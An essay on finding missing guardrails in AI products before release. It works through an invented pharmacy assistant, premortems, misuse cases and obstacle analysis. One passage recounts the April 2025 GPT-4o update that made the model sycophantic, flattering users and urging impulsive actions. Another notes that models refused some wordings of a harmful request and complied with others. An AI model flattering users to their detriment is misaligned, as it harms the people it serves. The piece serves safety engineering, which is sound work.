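# How adversarial thinking before release finds missing guardrails in AI products

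## What requirements leave out

Adversarial thinking before release means asking how a product could cause harm, while its makers can still change it. Companies now apply it to products that run on large language models. Most testing of such products checks them against written requirements, whereas adversarial thinking starts from possible harms, including those that nobody on the team has written about.

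A *requirement* is a written statement of what a product must or must not do, which testers can check the product against. The international standard *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2018) describes a requirement as the expression of a need, together with its constraints and conditions, so a requirement exists only where somebody has recognised a need. A *guardrail* is any measure that keeps a product from causing harm. It may be a way of training the model, a filter on its answers, a limit on its permissions, a confirmation step for the user, or a check by a person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses "safeguard" for much the same thing. A *guardrail gap* is a possible harmful behaviour of the product that no guardrail prevents, often because no requirement mentions it.

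*Red teaming* means trying to make a working system fail or cause harm, while acting as either an attacker or an ordinary user. The definition includes ordinary users because a system can cause harm even when the user means none, which is called *benign failure*. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), red teaming began as a strategic exercise in adversarial thinking and only later became a technical procedure. A *benchmark*, by contrast, is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems.

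### An invented pharmacy assistant

The running example is an invented product. A pharmacy chain adds an assistant to its shopping app. Customers describe in their own words what they want, and the assistant recommends over-the-counter goods, meaning those that a pharmacy may sell without a prescription. The team writes six requirements for it:

1. Recommend only items that are in stock.
2. Show the price and the customer rating of every item.
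3. Do not diagnose.
4. Refuse requests for prescription-only goods.
5. Answer within three seconds.
6. Use no offensive language.

All six are sensible, and testers can check every one of them. Suppose that they do, and that the assistant passes.

A customer with a heavy cold then writes that he has been taking two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) four times a day for his aching limbs. He asks for something to clear his nose. The assistant recommends a £5.49 box of cold-and-flu sachets, rated 4.7 out of 5, and says he can take one sachet up to four times a day, as the packet directs. The reply takes two seconds and ends by wishing him a quick recovery.

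Each sachet contains 1 g of paracetamol. The tablets already supply 4 g a day, the usual maximum for an adult, and four sachets bring the total to 8 g, enough to put him at risk of serious liver damage. Yet the conversation meets every requirement on the list. The sachets are in stock and need no prescription, the price and rating appear, the assistant named no illness the customer hadn't already named, and the answer is quick and polite. This is a benign failure, because the customer only wanted to breathe more easily.

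### Tests from the same list

More tests of the same kind would not have helped the team, because engineers take their test cases from the requirements. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists traceability to individual test cases as one mark of a good requirement, and *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) describes the same link, from requirements to tests of the whole system, as part of traditional software validation. This practice helps engineers find requirements that still lack a test, but it does not help them find tests that are needed but that no requirement calls for.

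Let *R* be the set of requirements the team wrote, and *N* the set the product needs to be safe. The tests depend only on *R*, so leaving out a requirement that belongs to *N* changes no test or result. A product can therefore get a perfect score with any number of requirements missing. A tester may still find the harm by luck. A test of whether prices appear could happen to produce the answer about the sachets, and a tester with some pharmacy training might recognize the problem. But the answer would still pass under the scoring rule, and the harm would be found only if someone read the answer for more than the price.

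Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks whether a product meets its requirements, from *validation*, which checks whether those requirements are the right ones. Gesina Schwalbe, in the verification chapter of *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), takes this distinction from the functional-safety standard for cars. In that standard, validation assesses whether the requirements suffice for safety or leave out certain types of failure or interaction. Schwalbe also points out that in machine learning, "validation" usually means a simple performance test on a selected dataset. A team can therefore report excellent validation results without having checked whether its requirements suffice.

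Requirements validation in the ISO/IEC/IEEE standard confirms that the requirements define the right system "individually and as a set". Each of the pharmacy's six requirements would pass an individual review, but they fail as a set. Under the standard, the right system is the one its stakeholders intend, and stakeholders include end users such as the man with the cold, whom nobody consulted.

Validation is harder for an AI product than for a brake. Schwalbe writes that engineers usually validate by testing the finished product extensively under real operating conditions, which requires them to sample those conditions reasonably well. Bengio and colleagues use the term "open-ended domains" for settings with so many possible scenarios that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use. A text box where customers can type anything is surely one. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues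 (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that validating that a specification matches the effects on society its writers want is fundamentally challenging. They add that failures of specification and validation have already led to incidents, including cases of psychosis and suicide among users of AI systems.

### Whether the model fills the gap by itself

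An objection to this is that a language model, unlike ordinary software, may warn the customer about paracetamol even if no requirement covers it, because the model was trained on a great deal of medical text.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet requirements that their prompts leave out. They assembled 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions). A language model drew up candidates from published prompts, from brainstorming about failures and from errors in earlier outputs, and human annotators picked the ones they found important. The researchers then wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements, and checked the answers against all 20. In 41.1% of cases, a model satisfied an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. Models did best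 on format requirements, such as opening with a summary. For conditional requirements, such as including a visa reminder when the trip is international, the figure fell to 22.9%.

A warning about a double dose of paracetamol is conditional in this way, since it matters only to a customer already taking the drug. The three models compared were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and o3-mini. Newer systems have overtaken them, so the percentages have probably risen, and a current model may well warn the man with the cold. Another finding seems more likely to last. When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, 5.9% of the unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, almost twice the rate for stated ones. A team that relies on the model to meet requirements it hasn't stated has no test to show when an update makes the model stop meeting them.

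The team also can't rely on writing every requirement into the prompt. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as more were added to one prompt. The newest models may cope better with long instructions, but somebody would still have to think of each requirement first.

### Three kinds of gap

Suppose the pharmacy team meets after the complaint to find out how it missed the double dose. Perhaps nobody had ever considered that two products might contain the same drug. The minutes of an old meeting might instead show that a pharmacist raised the possibility and the team decided to rely on the leaflet in the packet. Or the team may have built a guardrail that compares the ingredients of all items in a customer's basket, but it failed here because the customer had bought his tablets elsewhere.

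The customer suffers the same harm in each case, but the team has to respond differently. If nobody imagined the harm, the team needs a way to come up with harms it has not considered. If the team imagined the harm and judged it out of scope, more ideas will not help much, and somebody with authority has to reopen the decision. If a guardrail exists but does not cover the case, the team needs people who will try to get past it or use the product in ways its designers did not expect. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) instead classifies failures by the stage at which they arise, placing missing safety features among engineering failures, and unanticipated interactions and adversarial attacks among failures after deployment. That classification helps assign a repair to a department, but a team choosing a search method also needs to know whether nobody thought of a safety feature or somebody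 rejected it, which the classification does not show.

In April 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update that made its model GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to flatter users and agree with them even to their detriment. The updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's published statement of how its models should behave explicitly discouraged it. But none of the evaluations in the release process tracked it, and nobody had told the expert testers to look for it. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable figures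 and released the update. It began to withdraw the update within days.

Researchers at OpenAI were working on problems related to sycophancy, but their work had not yet reached the release process, so the launch went ahead as if sycophancy had been ruled out of scope. The case also complicates the argument about *R* and *N* above, because the written requirement existed but the test did not. OpenAI also says that the safety evaluations that could block a launch were mostly about direct harm by a malicious user. This matters for benign failure because the people sycophancy hurts are not malicious.

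There is plenty of evidence of guardrails with incomplete coverage. Casper and colleagues report a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 AI models already in commercial use. The developers had certainly anticipated requests for help with crimes and had trained the models to refuse them, but the models refused some wordings of a request and complied with others.

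### Failures of imagination

The hardest omissions to study are harms that nobody imagined, because they leave behind no meeting minutes or half-finished guardrails. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) is the best-known attempt to explain them in AI. It borrows its main concept from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who distinguished two ways in which forecasts go wrong. In a *failure of nerve*, the forecaster cannot conceive that something new is possible. In a *failure of imagination*, the forecaster expects the future to be simpler than it turns out to be. Boyarskaya and her co-authors thought that the AI field had largely overcome failures of nerve, since researchers and users had come to regard virtually every problem as open to some AI solution. They thought failures of imagination had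 become more serious because research now turned into applications so quickly and AI affected so much of life.

Their central claim is that people find it difficult to foresee a failure they haven't seen before, or one that occurs in a new context, even when it looks predictable in hindsight. The pharmacy example suggests why. After the complaint, the team knows that a customer's liver was damaged and only has to trace the harm back to two packets with the same ingredient. Before release, the team would have had to consider how every item in the shop might interact with every medicine, illness and habit a customer might have, and nothing marked out this combination as the one that mattered.

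Boyarskaya and colleagues doubt that a checklist of known harms is enough. Such lists tend to be general and often fail to account for differences between technologies, applications and the people they affect. They may even narrow people's thinking by suggesting which harms deserve attention. The pharmacy's own list shows some signs of this. Anybody who has read about chatbots would expect offensive language and amateur diagnosis, whereas the paracetamol problem is specific to selling medicines.

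Several features of AI products make harm even harder to foresee. A product can affect people who don't use it. For example, a music service affects the musicians whose work it ranks, and a website for rating professors affects the professors. Harm also depends on what a system allows people to do with its output, and in what circumstances. Components may also be reused for new purposes. Developers first built some classifiers to judge the sentiment of product reviews, and others later used them to predict suicidal intent. Scale adds to the difficulty. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the episode of April 2025, OpenAI wrote that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, across every culture and context, and conceded that a single default could not capture every preference.

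Boyarskaya and colleagues quote David Collingridge's 1982 work on the social control of technology, which describes the underlying problem. While a technology is young, its makers can change it easily but cannot foresee the need. By the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow. This dilemma is a reason to look for harm before release, when problems are easier to fix, but also a reason not to expect the search to find everything.

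The paper's evidence is modest. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asked authors to state the possible harmful consequences of their research, and Boyarskaya and her co-authors read 35 of the resulting papers. Some authors treated harm as a matter of war or mass disaster, assumed that only users could have bad intentions, or held that theoretical work was exempt from the exercise. One paper asserted that a failure of its method would have no negative ethical or societal consequences. Others did better, admitting uncertainty or describing concrete situations in which someone might suffer. Boyarskaya's paper lists these themes but doesn't count how often each appears.

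Statements of this sort don't show whether a researcher failed to imagine a harm or chose not to mention it. A researcher who wants her paper to make a good impression has a motive to leave out harms she can easily picture, and the paper examining these statements notes that some of them read like a sales pitch. It offers its diagnosis as a conjecture, which it should probably remain, since OpenAI's testers did notice that something was wrong.

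Where teams miss harms because they fail to imagine them, learning about other people's failures may help. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (2023) takes up the argument and adds that developers find it especially hard to imagine a harm when they have not seen a similar one before, which is a case for teaching them about past incidents. Boyarskaya and colleagues instead propose thinking systematically about who might suffer, what the system lets people do, and under what circumstances harm could occur. For the pharmacy assistant, the question about circumstances is the useful one. A customer who asks for a cold remedy is at home and ill, has probably been ill for a day or two, and has quite possibly taken something already, which leads easily to the question of what he took. Their paper does not test whether teams that work through such questions find more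 harms than teams that do not.

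## The premortem: assuming that the product has already failed

Researchers have run comparisons of that kind on the *premortem*, an exercise in which a team assumes that its project has failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein devised it for project teams. A team needs only a plan and a room to hold one, so it can do so while its product is still a list of requirements and easy to change.

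### Klein's procedure

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes an exercise that begins with a briefing on the plan. The leader then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Over the next few minutes, everyone independently writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally not mention for fear of being impolite. The leader asks each person in turn to read out one reason, starting with the project manager, and continues around the room until the team has recorded every reason. Afterward, the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

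EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), written by contractors who run sites for the US Department of Energy, explains two of these rules. Participants write in silence for up to 20 minutes because in ordinary brainstorming the most vocal people tend to dominate and the others follow. They then read out one reason at a time because a first speaker who read a whole list might cover everything the next person had written.

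NWS's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout based on an earlier book by Klein, describes a more theatrical version. The leader pretends to see in a crystal ball a disaster so complete that the team members no longer speak to one another, but the ball doesn't show the cause. After the session, the team deals with the two or three most worrying items on its list, meets again about the others, and reviews the list every three or four months. Regular reviews would suit a product built on a language model, since a new version of the model can fail requirements that the old one met.

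In one of Klein's cases, a project aimed to give new algorithms to military air-campaign planners. During the premortem, a man who had said nothing in the lengthy kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would not easily fit on certain laptops used in the field, so the software would take hours when users needed quick results. The developers had already created a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In another case, a senior executive blamed the imagined failure on a lack of time to prepare a business case before a corporate review, though nobody had mentioned time constraints during the 90-minute kickoff meeting.

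In both cases, the premortem brought out a problem that somebody in the room already knew about. Klein chose these cases to recommend his method, so they can't show how often a premortem turns up nothing.

In Klein's examples, the software runs slowly, the project misses a review, or interest wanes when the chief executive retires, but nobody gets hurt. A team that wants to find missing guardrails should therefore have its leader announce that the product has harmed someone, because people who hear only that it failed may well write about late delivery and poor sales.

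### A premortem on the pharmacy assistant

The invented pharmacy chain holds a premortem a month before it releases its assistant. The leader reads out the six requirements, then announces that it is next winter, that the assistant has made several customers ill, and that the chain has switched it off. Seven people write for five minutes.

The engineers write mostly about the model, which might diagnose somebody despite its instructions or invent a dose. The pharmacist writes about pregnant customers. A branch manager writes "recalled cough syrup", then explains what happens in her shop after a recall. The manufacturer announces that it has found contamination in a product, and head office emails the branches. Staff move the bottles from the shelf to the back room until a van collects them, which can take a week. The stock system still counts the bottles during that time because they are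 in the building.

Customers in the shop can't buy the syrup because it is no longer on the shelf. But the assistant takes its information from the stock system, so it would keep recommending the syrup, with the price and a rating of 4.6 out of 5. If a customer then ordered it through the app, an employee, perhaps a new one, would go to look for a bottle in the back room.

The first requirement is that the assistant recommend only items that are in stock, and the syrup is in stock. The engineers had assumed that the chain could sell anything in stock. The branch manager had never thought of this as a safety requirement, because in her shop a person decides what is safe to sell. No test of the requirement would have revealed the difference between "in stock" and "safe to sell". The product still needs an obvious guardrail, a recall list that overrides the stock count.

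It is harder to say whether the premortem deserves the credit, because the manager might have said the same thing if an engineer had asked her over lunch what worried her.

### Why announcing a failure might help

One proposed explanation is the *certainty frame*. When people ask what could go wrong with a plan, they usually still assume that it will work, and according to the NWS handout, this restricts their thinking without their noticing. Declaring that the plan has failed removes the assumption. Bettin, Steelman and colleagues (2022) note in *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System* that it also saves the team from arguing about how likely failure is. The team can then spend its time explaining the failure.

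The other explanation is that a premortem gives people a *licence to dissent*. Klein thinks that projects fail partly because people are reluctant to voice their reservations during planning, and a premortem makes voicing them the task. McDermott (2023) describes how Klein demonstrated the problem at a class on the method. He let the audience read the agenda and asked for comments, and nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events but had brushed them aside, and the audience learned only later that the question was part of the lesson. At her first premortem, two decades earlier, she had felt the opposite pressure, to say something insightful and prove that she belonged in the room. That pressure gets people talking, though it may also lead them to offer clever reasons over likely ones.

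The two explanations lead to different advice. If a premortem works because people treat the failure as certain, an engineer could usefully hold one alone. If it works because it gives people permission to voice doubts, it needs participants who have been keeping doubts to themselves, and an anonymous suggestion box might work just as well. Permission to speak also doesn't oblige anyone to act on what they hear. OpenAI's expert testers said that the GPT-4o update of April 2025 felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway.

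### What the 30% figure counts

The usual evidence for the certainty frame is a 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington on *prospective hindsight*, which means imagining that a future event has already occurred. According to Klein's article, they found that it increases "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

Collins's review of the evidence, *The premortem*, describes the result differently. People who imagined that the event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur, but Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess the quality of those reasons. The other account gives the same percentage but uses the word "correctly", which changes the claim from giving more reasons to being right more often.

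The difference matters to a team looking for missing guardrails. Suppose a product has five serious flaws, and the team lists ten reasons for failure, two of which describe real flaws. A 30% increase gives 13 reasons, but if the three extra ones are irrelevant, the team still knows about two of the five flaws and has a longer list to read. Klein's wording implies that the number of real flaws on the list should also rise by 30%, but counting reasons can't show whether it does.

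Klein's version has nevertheless spread, including to machine learning. *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) recommends the premortem to designers and repeats the claim that it increases people's ability to "correctly" identify reasons by 30%. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) contains nearly the same passage without the word "correctly". EFCOG tells its members that the technique improves the ability to identify risks by up to 30%. Readers of any of these would reasonably think that someone had measured how well people foresee problems.

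### What happens to confidence

Klein also claims that a premortem tempers people who are overinvested in a project. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested a similar claim in 2010. As Collins reports, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak, under five conditions. Some imagined that the plan had already failed, while others listed its pros and cons or only its cons. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

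The most informative comparison is between the premortem and the cons-only list. Both groups of students were allowed to find fault, but only the premortem group started by assuming that the plan had failed, so the difference between their results points to that assumption rather than the permission to criticize. The evidence is limited because one of the three researchers invented the technique and the students presumably had no stake in the plan.

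In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) asked 53 students to consider an email from their university's IT department telling them to change their passwords within five days because of a possible security breach. One group imagined that the plan had completely failed, another imagined that it had completely succeeded, and a control group did an unrelated task. Only the students who imagined failure differed from the control group, and their confidence fell more. Being certain of an outcome therefore does not seem to lower confidence by itself, since the students who imagined success were equally certain.

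In a second experiment, with 43 students, Keysor and her co-authors expected groups to lose more confidence than individuals, but found no significant difference. This is slight evidence against the licence to dissent, because a person working alone has nobody to dissent from. But an experiment that small would probably detect only a large difference. The printed statistics are also inconsistent, because an *F* value of 0.85 does not match a *p* value of .772, although 0.085 would. Students also risk little by criticising an email about passwords. The licence should matter most among employees whose own manager wrote the plan, and none of these experiments tested it with such employees.

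An older explanation competes with the certainty frame. Hirt and Markman (1995) proposed in *Multiple Explanation* that considering any plausible alternative outcome, not just the opposite one, leads people to simulate several alternatives and so judge with less bias. If that is why premortems lower confidence, announcing an unexpected partial success might work nearly as well as announcing a total disaster.

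### Better reasons, or only more of them

Lowering a team's confidence helps only if the team was overconfident. If a plan has a 60% chance of working and the team estimates 50%, a premortem that lowers the estimate to 40% makes the team's judgement worse. A longer list of possible failures doesn't prove better foresight either, because a team can fill it with failures that would never happen. To show that premortems improve foresight, researchers have to compare the failures people listed with failures that occurred.

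Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), in *How to catch a black swan*, came closest to doing so. According to Collins, they randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six people and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. All the teams received the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously used only a contact fuse. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

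A panel of senior faculty members then scored the results without knowing which technique had produced them. The panel rated each risk for creativity and plausibility, and counted it as a "quality" risk if it scored above 70 on both. Because the scenario came from a historical case, the panel could also check whether a team had found the case's "black swans", the hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic risks that the original project had missed. The premortem teams identified significantly more quality risks, proposed more effective changes to the plan, and were more successful at finding the black swans.

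The historical check makes this the best evidence that premortems find risks worth finding, since the other scores depend on the panel's opinion. But with teams of that size, the 101 people formed only about 20 teams, and they all worked on the same torpedo. Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan* (2018), reports that the premortem did better in three of its hypothesis tests, which suggests that some other comparisons were less clear.

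Brainstorming may also be easy to beat. Keysor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that groups produce fewer unique ideas when they brainstorm together than individuals do. If the premortem teams wrote in silence first, as Klein prescribes, the silence could account for part of their advantage. A team could get that part by having everyone silently write down what might go wrong, without announcing a failure. Gallop and his co-authors credit the premortem with neutralising "deliberate ignorance" and making it easier for people to offer different perspectives, which is close to the licence to dissent. But the premortem teams had that licence, the assumption of failure and perhaps the silence together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

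Records from working projects have larger numbers but no control group. At the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear site, contractors held 39 premortems in almost eight years and identified 1,232 risks, or about 32 per session. EFCOG found that of 425 risks that projects later carried into their official registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems and the rest from later reviews of individual project activities.

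The premortems came first, however, so they were credited with every risk that both methods would have found. The remaining 112 risks may be more informative, because the premortems missed them and a more systematic review found them. EFCOG reports that they included about the same proportion of major risks as the premortems' findings. EFCOG's explanation is that the later teams knew more about their projects, or that the reviews used guide lists and set topics. This is a reason for the pharmacy not to treat a one-afternoon premortem as a complete search.

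### Blaming causes outside the team's control

A premortem may also direct people towards the wrong kind of reason. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2022) found this in *Problems with Premortems*, which covers three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in all. The participants predicted the results of basketball playoffs or fantasy football, set themselves a health goal or, in the pilot, solved anagrams. Some imagined a bad outcome, and some imagined a good one (a "preparade"). Depending on the study, others imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise. Those who imagined an outcome listed at least two reasons for it.

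As in the student experiments, the premortem reduced overconfidence, most clearly when compared with imagining success. But participants who imagined failing tended to blame things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, rather than their own skill or effort. *Problems with Premortems* also reports that the groups acted no differently afterwards, although participants had the chance to improve their results, for instance by doing more research or updating a prediction.

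These were individuals thinking about their own predictions and goals, with no colleagues to add reasons and no project manager whose job was to revise a plan. Their lack of action may therefore not carry over to a product team. The tendency to blame outside causes seems more likely to carry over, since engineers can attribute almost any failure to a supplier, a regulator or a careless user. Two of the reasons Klein quotes with approval, a retiring chief executive and a change in a government agency's policy, are outside causes.

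A team can find a missing guardrail even when the cause of a failure is outside its control, by asking what its own product does when the event occurs. Even if the manufacturer is to blame for contaminated syrup, the pharmacy is to blame for recommending it after the recall. Bettin and colleagues applied this approach to a real system, a tablet that people in rural communities with little computer experience could borrow from a library to reach a human tutor by video. Their team of six listed network and server failures that they could not prevent, then proposed that the software detect them and tell users that the problem was temporary and not their fault.

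Bettin's team held two premortems in about an hour and a half, one on the tutoring session and one on borrowing and returning the device. They listed 17 failures in the first and 13 in the second. Of their 33 proposed solutions, 15 had not occurred to any of them before. The designers also noticed that they had been assuming goodwill from borrowers and librarians. A borrower might damage the tablet and hide it, or install malicious software, and a librarian might be less enthusiastic than those who had helped so far. Such discoveries matter for an AI product because they make designers consider users whom the requirements never describe. However, this is a case report with no comparison group. The team judged for itself which ideas were new, and the facilitator, Elizabeth Veinott, had spent years studying the technique.

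Experience in government is also favourable and equally hard to weigh. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) used premortems on national-security strategies. Miller recalls that his team learned something new from the exercise in every one of a couple of dozen reviews, which is encouraging, but learning something new is an easy standard to meet. They also warn that participants may use a premortem to water a plan down or to drag it out in a futile effort to remove all risk. Because news of a session might leak, they held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. A company worried about lawsuits may also be tempted to keep no record, but a finding that nobody writes down is unlikely to become a product requirement.

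Bettin and her co-authors state that a premortem does not guarantee a complete list of risks, and that in high-hazard work it can complement more deliberate methods but not replace them. It draws on what the people in the room know or can imagine. EFCOG therefore suggests inviting a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection to the project, and Bettin's team suggests consulting lists of known risks alongside people's own ideas. Software that suggests harms could serve a similar purpose. If the pharmacy had invited only engineers, the cough syrup would probably not have appeared on anyone's list, however vividly the leader described the disaster.

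## Deriving failures from the specification

After the premortem at the Savannah River Site, reviewers went through each project activity by activity. Requirements engineers and safety engineers have developed several similar methods, in which an analyst works through a description of the product, even a rough one, with a fixed set of questions. The search therefore depends less than a premortem does on who is in the room.

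Three of these methods suit a product that is still mostly a written design. To write *misuse cases*, analysts go through the product's features and describe how each could lead to harm. In *obstacle analysis*, they take a goal and work out what would prevent it from being met. In *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), they list the commands and decisions that control a system and work out when each would be dangerous.

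### Misuse cases

Software engineers often describe a feature as a *use case*, a short account of the steps by which somebody gets something done with the system. One of the invented pharmacy's use cases might be "get a recommendation", in which a customer asks for a product, the assistant looks up what the account has bought before and suggests something, and the customer puts it in the basket. A *misuse case* takes the same form but describes something the system must not allow. Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl, who developed the technique, define it as a completed sequence of actions that causes loss to the organisation or to a particular stakeholder (quoted in Lingham, Tang and colleagues, 2020, *Implementation of Security Features in Software Development Phases*).

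The word "completed" matters because a team can agree that the assistant might breach somebody's privacy and then do nothing about it. The writer of a misuse case has to set down who does what, in what order, and who is worse off at the end. Sindre and Opdahl published a template for this. The example below fills in its main fields for a couple who share an account.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Learn what a partner has bought |
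| Misuser | Anyone who shares the account. He needs no technical skill and may mean no harm. |
| Preconditions | Two people use one account, and the assistant draws on its purchase history. |
| Basic path | 1. A woman buys a pregnancy test. 2. Her partner opens the app and asks for a multivitamin. 3. The assistant recommends one for pregnant women. 4. He wonders why, and guesses. |
| Alternative path | He already suspects something, and asks the assistant what the household may need to reorder. |
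| Mitigation points | At step 1, the app could offer to keep the purchase out of the history. At step 3, the assistant could ignore purchases of a sensitive kind. |
| Worst outcome | He is violent, and she had good reason not to tell him. |

The assistant met all six of the pharmacy's requirements. It also never mentioned the pregnancy test, so a filter that stopped it from reading out old orders would not have helped. Because the template ties each possible guardrail to a step, the team can see that the guardrail needs to act before the recommendation appears.

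Sindre and Opdahl draw use cases and misuse cases in the same diagram, with misuse cases as black ovals, and connect them with two types of arrow. A *threatens* arrow runs from a misuse case to the use case it endangers. Here, "learn what a partner has bought" threatens "buy a health product", since people who fear exposure will stop buying. A *mitigates* arrow runs from a use case to a misuse case it makes less likely or less harmful. The team might add the use case "hide a purchase" and draw a *mitigates* arrow from it to "learn what a partner has bought". Any misuse case without a *mitigates* arrow pointing to it is a guardrail gap the team has found but not yet addressed.

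The new feature needs the same scrutiny as the old ones. A customer who has come to depend on codeine tablets could use "hide a purchase" to keep the assistant from noticing how many she buys. So the team draws another black oval for this misuse, which threatens the guardrail the team just added.

Security researchers John McDermott and Chris Fox had proposed something similar in 1999, called an *abuse case*. An abuse case also describes a complete interaction with a harmful result. But McDermott and Fox kept abuse cases in a separate model, without arrows to the product's ordinary functions, and paid more attention to the attacker's resources, skills and objectives. Those details help a team decide how strong a defence it needs against a criminal gang, but they add little when the attacker is a man who knows the passcode to the family tablet. In that case, it is more important to know which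 ordinary feature revealed the secret.

Neither technique supplies the idea for a misuse case. The template makes a half-formed idea precise, but somebody still had to think of the couple. Lingham and colleagues sensibly advise planners to think both as a user and as an attacker, but they don't specify which users or attackers. They put misuse cases in the planning phase, before any design exists, because developers who look for vulnerabilities at the end of a project often find many and have to make abrupt changes. Their paper reviews published work and gives no figures on how many problems misuse cases uncover.

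### Obstacle analysis

A list of features doesn't show why anybody wanted them. In goal-oriented requirements engineering, analysts recover the reasons by asking "why?" about each requirement. The pharmacy's assistant must refuse requests for prescription-only goods because a medicine can hurt someone if nobody has checked that it is right for them. That reason also applies to medicines sold without a prescription, so the team can set the goal that every medicine the assistant recommends is safe for the person who will take it. None of the six requirements covers this goal.

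Axel van Lamsweerde and Emmanuel Letier set out in 2000 how to search for the ways in which such a goal could fail. Let *G* be the goal and *D* the *domain facts*, meaning what is true of the world whatever the product does. A condition *O* is an *obstacle* to *G* if it passes two tests:

- *O* and *D* together imply not-*G*, so the goal fails whenever *O* holds.
- *O* is consistent with *D*, so nothing known about the world rules it out.

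The analyst works backwards, assuming that the assistant has recommended a medicine that is unsafe for the person taking it, then looking for a domain fact that would make it unsafe. For example, aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness, in children, so British packets warn against giving it to anyone under 16. The goal therefore fails if the assistant recommends aspirin for somebody under 16. This could happen even though children don't have accounts with the pharmacy, because the buyer might be shopping for a child.

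"The buyer is shopping for a child" fails the first test on its own, because the assistant might still recommend a children's syrup. The analyst has to add conditions until the goal is certain to fail. For example, a mother asks for something for a fever without mentioning that it is for her nine-year-old, and the assistant assumes the account holder is the patient and recommends aspirin. With these conditions the implication holds, and each added condition suggests a guardrail. The assistant could ask who the medicine is for. It could also avoid recommending aspirin whenever it doesn't know the patient's age.

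The second test limits the list to failures that could happen. If the app's catalogue contains no antibiotics, the team need not worry that the assistant will recommend the wrong one. But the test is reliable only if the facts are correct. Before the premortem, the pharmacy's engineers believed that the chain could safely sell anything in stock. If they had written that belief into *D*, a recalled cough syrup that was still in stock would have contradicted it, and they would have struck it off the list as impossible.

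Van Lamsweerde and Letier call a list of obstacles complete if, given *D*, the goal must hold whenever none of the listed obstacles occurs. No team will complete the list for a goal about the safety of every medicine for every customer, but analysts can still use the definition to ask whether the goal could fail even if nothing on the list happened. Suppose every buyer is over 16 and shopping for himself. The man with the cold who was already taking paracetamol fits that description, yet the goal failed for him.

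### Turning a model's failures into requirements

Obstacle analysis is harder for a product that learns, because nobody has written down how it behaves. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from observed failures. Its framework, REAL ("Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn - and Fail"), adds a *specification* *S* to the goal *G* and the domain facts *D*. For a learning system, *S* includes the training data, the trained model and the rules around it. The aim is for *D* and *S* together to guarantee *G*. A failure is a particular setting in which they don't.

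The example is a simulated car that has to brake for pedestrians. An image-recognition model looks for people in the camera picture, and a simple controller brakes when the model is confident enough it has found one. A program generates scenarios from a written grammar of things that can vary, such as the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction. It favours scenarios that lead to collisions, late braking or needless braking.

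The engineers then check whether each failure is *admissible*, meaning that the scenario is physically plausible and within the conditions they designed the car for. This check serves the same purpose as van Lamsweerde and Letier's consistency test. The engineers group the failures that pass and look for the condition each group shares. The car detected adults fairly reliably but consistently failed to detect children, so Bennaceur and her co-authors derived the obstacle "pedestrian size too small". They derived another, "adverse weather", from failures in fog.

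The two obstacles affect different parts of the argument. In fog, the engineers' domain assumption that pedestrians are visible can fail. The car misses the child even though she is in plain view, so that fault is in the specification. An engineer who saw only a list of missed detections might treat both as the same defect.

Bennaceur and colleagues tried repairs of several kinds:

| Repair | Result |
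|---|---|
| Use a larger recognition model | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but each picture took 28% longer to process, and the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Retrain on 1,000 labelled images of children | Collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather |
| Retrain on 50 examples of failures | Almost no improvement |
| Brake gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

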